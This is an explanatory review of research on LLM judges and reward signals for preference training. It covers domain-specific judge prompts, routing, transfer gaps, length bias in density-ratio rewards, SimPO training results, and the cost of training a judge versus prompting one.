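The example's domain hardly affects Safety or Reasoning scores. The group averages differ by at most 1.2 points on Safety and half a point on Reasoning. A Chat Hard example produced the best Safety score of all 17 prompts, 91.9. A Chat Hard example also tied with a reasoning example for the best Reasoning score, 89.7.

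In the main table, the code and mathematics prompt scored 89.7 on Reasoning, the same as the best of the eight reasoning examples. The average of the eight is 87.7, no better than the generic prompt without an example. The code and mathematics prompt's apparent lead of 1.9 points could therefore come from one favourable example.

Chat Hard seems to benefit from its own examples, though by less than the main table suggests. Its six examples average 65.3, which is 3.2 points above the safety examples and 4.2 above the reasoning ones. Three of them beat every example from the other two pools, but the weakest scored 59.9, slightly below the generic prompt.

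The judge also seems to get worse at ordinary answers (Chat) as it gets better at trick answers (Chat Hard). Among the Chat Hard examples, the one with the highest Chat Hard score (69.3) had the lowest Chat score (88.8), and the one with the lowest Chat Hard score had the highest Chat score (94.7).

The reason for the gain isn't obvious from the examples. Xu and colleagues' printed example for Chat Hard ranks a full explanation of photosynthesis above "Plants use sunlight to make food." In many RewardBench Chat Hard pairs, the worse answer is the more polished one, so favoring detail should make the judge less accurate. But the judge is also instructed to look for answers that fully address the question, which could help it reject a polished answer to a different question. The prompt's name may therefore not show which part of it produced the gain.

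The study doesn't state which system prompt accompanied the examples. If it was always the safety guidelines, they could account for the high Safety scores. If each pool had its own domain's guidelines, the table compares whole domain prompts, and the domain matters even less than the examples alone would suggest. The second possibility fits the numbers better, because one safety example gives nearly the same scores as the safety prompt in the main table, and one reasoning example gives nearly the same scores as the code and mathematics prompt.

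### How large a gap has to be

A transfer gap compares two prompts on the same pairs, so only the pairs that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong affect it. If such pairs make up a share q of n pairs, the standard error of a small gap is roughly

√(q/n).

If the safety prompt and the code and mathematics prompt differ in this way on 5% of the 740 Safety pairs, the standard error is about 0.8 points. The observed gap of 1.1 points, or about eight pairs, could then easily be chance. The 5% is a guess, because Xu and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed. A larger share would make the gap even less certain.

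The same formula gives the number of pairs a developer needs. For a gap G, written as a fraction, to be twice its standard error, n must be about 4q/G². With q at 5%, that is 80 pairs for a gap of 5 points, 500 for 2 points, and 2,000 for 1 point. Few developers have 2,000 labelled pairs in every domain, so most should probably ignore gaps of a point or so.

Testing on more pairs can't remove the variation between examples. On Reasoning, the eight reasoning examples scored between 85.8 and 89.7. That 3.9-point range slightly exceeds the largest transfer gap between domain prompts on Reasoning, which is 3.8 points. Comparing one example from each domain mostly measures differences between the individual examples, so a developer has to try several from each domain and compare the averages to learn whether the domain matters.

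Choosing the safety guidelines by their RewardBench scores probably also inflates the safety prompt's accuracy on Safety. The other prompts probably lack that advantage, so the transfer gaps on Safety look larger than they would on new pairs.

The small gaps may also depend on the readout, since a two-model ratio keeps its general preference even under an irrelevant prompt. A judge that generates a verdict might ignore an irrelevant rubric or try to apply it, and the Qwen3 rubric study has no scores for mismatched rubrics that would show which.

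### Tasks that look alike

A prompt can fail to transfer even between similar tasks, as an early experiment showed. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested how a prompt's grammar affects language models that classify text. One of their models, OPT-IML 1.3B, had 1.3 billion parameters and had already been trained on both of the film-review datasets in the test. With the prompt "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie.", it classified 97.6% of reviews from the IMDB website correctly as positive or negative. With the same prompt, it did barely better than guessing on the other dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

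The winning prompt was a statement. Ten prompts in that form averaged 92% on IMDB but 64% on the second dataset, while ten prompts phrased as questions averaged about 92% on one and 93% on the other. The IMDB results alone gave no reason to avoid statements. The model is long obsolete and the task was simpler than judging, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current judges. But a search for the best prompt on one dataset can still settle on a form that works only there.

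Results were more encouraging across a set of closely related conversations. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric for emotional support with nine qualities, such as naming a feeling accurately and not rushing to give advice. They applied it to 30 scenarios in each of seven sub-domains, including grief, loneliness and identity crises. They then dropped two qualities that overlapped with others and checked whether the shorter rubric still ranked chatbots in the same order.

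The short rubric ranked the chatbots in almost the same order as the long one, with a rank correlation of 0.96 overall and 0.98 on sub-domains that were not used to choose its criteria. One set of criteria could therefore serve several related situations. However, the experiment did not compare rankings between sub-domains such as grief and loneliness, so a chatbot could still rank high in one and low in another.

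The shared rubric also may not measure what people want, even when different judges apply it consistently to new material. On 74 real support conversations from an existing dataset, the scores of three other judge models had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with those of the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges' scores correlated only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings.

Small judges may gain less from such a rubric. When Huang and colleagues rewrote their criteria as things a judge could count, disagreement among strong judges fell by 85%, but the rewrite barely affected the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

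### Keeping the ranking and keeping the verdicts

Ranking chatbots correctly is much easier than judging each pair of answers correctly, because errors on individual answers partly cancel out in an average. Suppose one chatbot's answers are better than another's by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, and the judge's rating of each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The error in the difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the judge rates the better chatbot's answer higher only 59% of the time. Over 100 requests, the standard deviation of the error in the average difference falls to about 0.21 points, and the judge ranks the two chatbots correctly 99% of the time.

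*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) also found that judges agreed more on the ranking of models than on the scores of individual answers. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 rated the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. The average correlation between judges was 0.99 for their rankings of the models and 0.72 for their scores of individual answers. Ranking was easier still because the models ranged from untuned base models to advanced reasoning models.

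A prompt that preserves a ranking in a new domain may therefore still change many verdicts. That may not matter to a developer who wants to know which of two chatbots is better, but it matters more when the verdicts become training data, because each verdict then labels a particular pair.

Averaging cancels out only errors that point in different directions. If a prompt makes a judge favour a style of answer that one chatbot uses more than another, a larger test will make the wrong ranking look more certain. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, January 2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on whether the judge's prompt mentions the domain. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in several ways and tested it on cooking questions from Reddit, with GPT-5-nano comparing each answer with a human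 reply.

One prompt had the judge assess general helpfulness. The other also had it penalise answers written in the style of the wrong domain, such as a reply about roasting a turkey that reads like an engineer's analysis of heat and fat. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won. All the models were first fine-tuned on example answers, and some were then trained on preferences with DPO.

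| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned only: general prompt | Fine-tuned only: cooking prompt | DPO added: general prompt | DPO added: cooking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60.1 | 57.1 | 61.5 | 57.6 |
| Engineering and cooking | 60.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Cooking | 64.9 | 61.5 | 64.7 | 61.9 |
| Cooking, answers by a larger model | 76.0 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 79.0 |

(In the first three rows, DPO used preferences between engineering answers. In the last, it used preferences for the larger model's cooking answers.)

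Switching from the general prompt to the cooking prompt changes the win rates by between −3.8 and +3.5 points, enough to reorder the models. The DPO model with mixed fine-tuning data rises from last of the eight to fifth, and the top two models swap places. Among the models with mixed data, DPO appears to lower the win rate under the general prompt but raise it slightly under the cooking prompt.

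The large differences between models remain when the prompt changes. Both models trained on the larger model's answers stay more than 10 points ahead of the rest. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two prompts is 0.79, so the prompt mainly affects the order of models with similar scores.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that general judge prompts hide failures to adapt. With the general prompt, models trained on engineering questions seemed to do about as well on cooking. Their conclusion could explain why the engineering models lost points under the cooking prompt, but the model fine-tuned only on real cooking answers also lost 3.5 points, slightly more than its engineering counterpart. The cooking prompt must therefore be penalising something besides an engineer's style. The study's human raters answered only the general question of which reply was more helpful,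 so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that the cooking prompt is more accurate than the general one.

### One rubric for everything

Weak evidence suggests that a single fixed rubric is a poor fit for varied tasks. In one experiment, Song and colleagues had Claude write rubrics that the other judges then used for scoring. In another condition, all three judges reused the same precomputed rubrics throughout. Average agreement between judges was slightly lower with the reused rubrics, falling from 0.606 to 0.589 on answers by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.649 to 0.591 on answers by Qwen3-235B. They suggest that rigidly reusing rubrics across diverse tasks creates mismatches.

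However, the averages cover different judges, because the higher figure in each comparison comes from Gemini and GPT alone and the lower one from all three pairings of the judges. Agreement between Gemini and GPT fell much further, to 0.420 and 0.308, but there are no earlier figures for the pairings with Claude. The experiment also had no human labels, so lower agreement might not mean lower accuracy. It didn't measure a transfer gap, because it never applied one task's rubric to another task.

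The same study gives a clearer sign that a method's effect depends on the domain. Song and colleagues asked judges to state what they knew about a subject before writing a rubric for it. This raised the correlation between judges by 0.27 on academic writing and 0.22 on education, but lowered it by 0.06 on literature. All three judges could recall the conventions of academic writing, while knowing more about literature gives judges more ways to differ. A prompt built on an agreed standard may therefore be easier to share between judges than one about taste.

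*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a theorem that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality with which the list's scores have no correlation. This is because a finite list measures a limited number of features, and what people want can depend on a feature outside it. For example, a rubric that covers only clarity, politeness and safety would give a correct sorting function and a buggy one the same score if both were equally clear, polite and safe.

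The theorem guarantees that such a standard exists, but a developer may never encounter it. On RewardBench, three prompts for quite different subjects scored within 2 points of each other on Safety, so a fixed prompt can work on more tasks than the worst case suggests. But any one benchmark tests only some of those tasks, and Chen and colleagues warn that editing a rubric can lower accuracy in another domain while leaving benchmark accuracy intact. After changing a prompt, a developer should rerun every test in its row of the table, including those in domains the change wasn't meant to affect.

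## Using one prompt or several to label training data

A judge that labels training data has to compare answers for any request a user might make. The developer can use the same prompt for every request, or write several and choose between them with a router, a classifier that assigns each request to a domain.

### How routing works

Xu and colleagues sorted requests into three domains: safety, code and mathematics, and general chat. Their system handles each request in three steps.

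1. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, reads the request and names its domain. It works from a description of the categories, without any sorted examples.
2. The system adds the domain's guidelines and one worked example, drawn at random from the domain's pool. Chat requests get no prompt, because the density ratio did best on ordinary chat without one.
3. The density ratio scores each candidate answer under that prompt.

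The router chooses a prompt based only on the request, so all the answers to one request get the same prompt. This matters because rewards under the safety prompt aren't comparable with rewards under the mathematics prompt.

Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the two 7-billion-parameter judges combined, so the whole system is not small. But the router runs only once per request, no matter how many answers the judges score. A much smaller model might sort requests well enough, though Xu and colleagues did not try one.

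### What routing errors cost

To see how much accuracy the router loses, Xu and colleagues compared it with perfect routing, where every RewardBench pair gets the prompt for its true category.

| Routing | Prompt for chat requests | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | 92.2 | 60.5 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 83.4 |
| Mixtral | None | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 |
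| Perfect | Chat-hard | 89.1 | 69.7 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 84.9 |

The first two rows use the same prompts, so routing errors lower the score by 0.8 points. (The router's category scores actually average 82.4, which would make the loss 0.9.) The 84.9 in the last row comes from a different set of prompts, which uses the chat-hard prompt for all chat requests. Xu and colleagues did not run Mixtral with this set, so the gap between 84.9 and 82.6 does not measure routing errors.

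If the router sends a share m of a domain's requests to a prompt with a transfer gap G, the domain loses about m × G in accuracy. Confusing safety with mathematics lowers accuracy only slightly, because each prompt works almost as well on the other's domain. Sending a mathematics request to chat lowers it much more, because the request then gets no prompt, and the gap is 15.9 points. The router's 1.7-point loss on Reasoning is consistent with sending about one reasoning request in nine to chat, although the study doesn't report which mistakes the router made.

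A developer could reduce this loss by giving chat requests the generic prompt instead of no prompt. On RewardBench, this would lower accuracy by about a point on Chat and not at all on Chat Hard, and the model would keep most of its accuracy on mathematics requests misrouted as chat.

The router also did not beat a single prompt on this benchmark. It scored 82.6 overall, compared with 83.0 for the code and mathematics prompt and 83.5 for the chat-hard prompt when each was used throughout. The unprompted ratio scored 77.2, so the improvement comes from having a prompt, and choosing the prompt by domain adds nothing measurable.

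### Training a chatbot on the labels

RewardBench tests a judge on fixed pairs of answers, many with a clear difference between the two. Labelling training data, however, often means picking the best of many similar answers from one model, so Xu and colleagues also trained a chatbot on labels made with different prompts.

The requests came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each. The chosen answer was the one with the highest reward. The rejected answer was picked at random from the rest, after applying a length threshold meant to keep the two similar in length. Every set of labels used the same 32 answers per request, so only the choice of pairs differed.

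They then trained the same Llama model on these pairs with the method from *SimPO* (2024), which minimises

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log p(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log p(y_l|x) − γ ).

Here y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. The constant β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should outscore the rejected one. The loss does not contain the domain prompt, so the prompt affects training only through the choice of pairs.

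Xu and colleagues tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, in which a large model compares each answer with a reference model's answer. AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. ArenaHard, a set of 500 mostly technical requests, does not correct for length. The two tests measure length differently, so the lengths in the table are comparable only within a column.

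| Prompt used for labelling | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2 length | ArenaHard | ArenaHard length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 22.9% | 22.6% | 1,899 | 22.3% | 596 |
| None | 39.9% | 40.1% | 2,008 | 34.6% | 571 |
| Safety throughout | 30.0% | 44.7% | 2,850 | 39.4% | 777 |
| Code and mathematics throughout | 36.0% | 33.1% | 1,853 | 30.4% | 545 |
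| Routed | 40.7% | 46.1% | 2,229 | 37.4% | 643 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that applying a prompt written for one domain to every request hurts the result. The code and mathematics prompt supports this conclusion. On both tests, its labels produced a worse chatbot than labels made with no prompt, even though it had raised the judge's RewardBench score by almost six points. A developer who chose a labelling prompt by its RewardBench score would have been misled here.

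The safety prompt's results fit the paper's conclusion only on the length-controlled measure, where it trails routing by 10.7 points. On ArenaHard, the chatbot trained on the safety prompt's labels scored highest in the study, two points above the one trained with routing. It also gave by far the longest answers, with a length of 2,850 on AlpacaEval's measure, compared with 2,229 for routing.

### Why the safety prompt may have won on length

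Length could have entered at two points: when the judge picked the answers for training, and when the benchmark's judge compared the results.

The density ratio reward sums one log-ratio per token. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, notes that in ordinary DPO this sum makes the gap between two answers depend partly on their lengths, and that dividing by length removes the bias. Suppose the strong model gives every token a log-probability 0.05 higher than the weak model does. A 200-token answer then has a reward of 10 and a 400-token answer 20, even though their quality per token is the same. If a prompt raises the difference to 0.07 per token, the rewards become 14 and 28, and the longer answer's lead grows from 10 to 14.

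Choosing the best of many answers makes this worse, because it selects the extremes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used a log-ratio to pick the best and worst of 16 answers to each request. The winners were 1,031 characters longer than the losers on average. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for every character and chose its size so that winners and losers were about equally long. Choosing the penalty this way requires no human labels. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results after one round of training a 7-billion-parameter model on the labels.

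| Penalty per character | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 (equal lengths) | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Even the raw win rate rose with the moderate penalty, so length bias had been making the labels worse as well as making the answers longer. Doubling the penalty overcorrected for this bias.

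A test on fixed pairs may not reveal the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that a DPO model's log-ratio is weakly related to answer length on data like its training set, but much more strongly related on answers the trained model writes.

However, a general length bias can't fully explain the safety result. The unprompted ratio also sums over tokens, but its labels made the chatbot's AlpacaEval answers only 6% longer than before training. The safety prompt's labels made them 50% longer, despite the length threshold. Something in the safety prompt probably favours longer answers, perhaps the guidelines that ask for practical guidance, general advice and professional resources. The worked examples may not be the cause, since the preferred response in the hacking example is the shorter refusal.

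The results also suggest that the benchmarks rewarded longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length cuts the safety model's win rate from 44.7% to 30.0% but raises that of the code and mathematics model. On ArenaHard, the four models in the table trained on these labels rank exactly in order of answer length. *SimPO* warns that ArenaHard may favour longer answers because it lacks a length penalty.

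Longer answers do not necessarily win more often on ArenaHard, though. In the SimPO experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained without dividing the loss by length wrote longer answers than one trained with the division (851 against 699) but won less often (9.4% against 16.6%), partly because it repeated itself. The safety model's extra text might therefore contain something useful. To find out, a developer could set a length penalty for each prompt so that the winning answers are equally long in all the label sets, then train and compare again.

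Neither benchmark measures what the safety prompt is for, and the study did not test whether the trained chatbots refused harmful requests or needlessly refused harmless ones. A developer might accept a lower win rate in exchange for better refusals, but these results don't show whether the safety prompt improved refusals.

### How far one training run can be trusted

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. For models trained from the same Llama starting point, *SimPO* reports a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates and 95% intervals of about ±2 points on ArenaHard. Routing's 0.8-point lead over no prompt on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 is well within such a margin, and the safety prompt's two-point lead over routing on ArenaHard could also be due to chance. The 10.7-point and 7.0-point losses against routing are much harder to attribute to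 chance.

Those margins reflect only the choice of test questions. Training again with a different random seed would add variation, but Xu and colleagues published only one result per label set. For each set, they searched over three learning rates and two values of β, but did not state which score they used to choose the best combination.

Two teams separately used SimPO to train the same Llama model on data labelled with ArmoRM, a trained reward model, and their results give some idea of how much scores vary. Xu and colleagues got 55.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 30.6% on ArenaHard, while the SimPO researchers got 53.7% and 36.5%. The recipes were not identical, but the 5.9-point difference on ArenaHard is almost as large as the gap between routing and the code and mathematics prompt.

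The experiment also used only one starting model and one set of requests. If more of the requests were about dangerous subjects, a safety prompt would fit a larger share of them, so the ranking of the prompts could change.

The strongest evidence for routed prompts comes from a second, weaker pair of judges, a fine-tuned Mistral model and its base model, neither tuned on preferences. Without prompts, their labels barely improved the chatbot. With routed prompts, its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.3% to 27.5% and its ArenaHard score from 23.5% to 30.4%. Its answers stayed about as long as the original chatbot's, so length is unlikely to explain the improvement over the original. But Xu and colleagues did not test this pair with the same prompt for every request, so the gain may come from using any domain prompt rather than from matching the prompt to the request.

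### Training a reward model instead

A trained reward model doesn't require choosing a prompt, because it learns its standard from labelled comparisons. One such model, ArmoRM, has 8 billion parameters and, according to Chen and colleagues, learned from about a million preferences. It scores 90.4 on RewardBench. The chatbot trained on its labels won 55.2% of length-controlled comparisons, 14.5 percentage points more than the one trained on labels from routed prompts. It also gave the shortest answers, with a length of 1,651.

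Xu and colleagues' claim that their method outperforms labels from leading reward models holds only on ArenaHard, where routing scored 37.4% and ArmoRM's labels scored 30.6%. The SimPO team got 36.5% with the same reward model, less than a point below routing. For general helpfulness, a developer would probably do better to download an existing reward model, which requires neither new labels nor a router.

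Training a reward model does not always give better labels than using a log-ratio. Chen and colleagues compared each method's labels for 500 pairs of answers with GPT-4o's. The log-ratio agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained from the same base on the same 60,000 preferences, and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. The test somewhat favoured the log-ratio, because the pairs came from a set built by using a length-corrected version of it to pick the best and worst answers. The log-ratio therefore gave widely different scores to the two answers in most pairs.

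Handling several domains is also a problem for very small reward models. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained models with 150 and 400 million parameters. Each model reads a short instruction and both answers, then fills in a blank with the number of the better answer. Some were trained on a single domain and others on all three together. The scores are for RewardBench, with the two chat categories merged.

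| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One model for all domains, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

Specialising adds 10.8 points at 400 million parameters, far more than routing added to Xu and colleagues' prompted judge. Even the 150-million-parameter specialists beat the larger general model on average. But these scores depend on each request reaching the right specialist, so a developer would still need a router. Pan tried to avoid needing one by averaging the specialists' weights, but the merged model did not do well in every domain. The models may be too small, since ArmoRM handles all the categories with 8 billion parameters.

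### Training with few labels in the new domain

Collecting labels is often the main obstacle to training a judge for a new domain. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use labels from one domain and unlabelled text from another. Their model, built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, has two outputs. One is a reward, trained on the labelled comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other is a critic, which learns to tell the two domains apart. Meanwhile, the language model learns internal representations that make the domains hard to distinguish, so the reward has to rely on features that both share.

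They prove that

error on the new domain ≤ error on the labelled domain + (K/2) · W,

where W is the distance between the two domains' data and K limits how sharply the reward can change. The proof assumes that one standard of quality applies in both domains. If a developer wants bare refusals to dangerous requests and full explanations everywhere else, making the domains look alike will not supply that policy.

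One of their experiments compares prompting and training with the same ten labelled safety comparisons. The researchers repeated it with three different sets of ten.

| Use of the ten comparisons | Accuracy on the three sets |
|---|---|
| As examples in the prompt | 60%, 64%, 65% |
| To train a reward model | 82%, 86%, 85% |
| To train a reward model, with 130,000 unlabelled examples | 85%, 97%, 94% |

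Training clearly made better use of the examples than prompting did, but Gemma 2B is a weak model to prompt, and newer small models may get more from ten examples. The test was also unusually easy, since a reward model trained on the full set of labels scored 100%.

The method worked less well when the training and test domains differed more. When the labels came from short arguments and the test used long student essays, its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings. Ordinary training on the short arguments gave 0.52, and training on labelled essays gave 0.86. Labels from the new domain are still worth collecting for a task that differs this much.

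### When training is worth its cost

Training costs money once and can save some on every later judgement. If it costs C and lowers the price of a judgement from c₁ to c₂, it pays for itself after

N = C / (c₁ − c₂)

judgements. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter judge at about $340 to $690. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests step-by-step instructions written by language models, gives about $15 as the price of 7,000 judgements by GPT-5, or 0.2 cents each. At those prices, a $500 judge would need to replace at least 230,000 GPT-5 judgements. Scoring 32 answers to each of 60,000 requests takes 1.9 million, so one large labelling job could cover the cost.

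*How2Everything* made this switch by training Qwen3-8B on 73,000 GPT-5 labels. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of a human-labelled test set and with the human majority on 80.5%. At the price above, the labels would have cost about $156.

If the developer already runs a small prompted judge, training one instead saves little more than the time spent processing the prompt, so training is worthwhile only if it produces better labels. It makes sense when the standard is stable and the developer has thousands of reliable comparisons. Prompting is a better fit when the standard is new, unusual or likely to change, because rewriting a guideline takes far less work than relabelling data and training again.

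Several prompts and a router are worth using when the domains need conflicting policies and the request alone shows which policy applies. Otherwise, a single prompt is easier to maintain. Before labelling all the data with it, the developer should train a chatbot on a small batch of its labels and check the length of the chatbot's answers.

Some methods train only a small part of the judge. *SAJA* uses one fixed rubric prompt, makes one model call per item, and trains a small add-on to convert the scores into ratings that match people's. It works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model's internal activations instead of its written verdict, an approach Xie and colleagues also used. Both methods need some labelled data, but neither requires retraining the language model.
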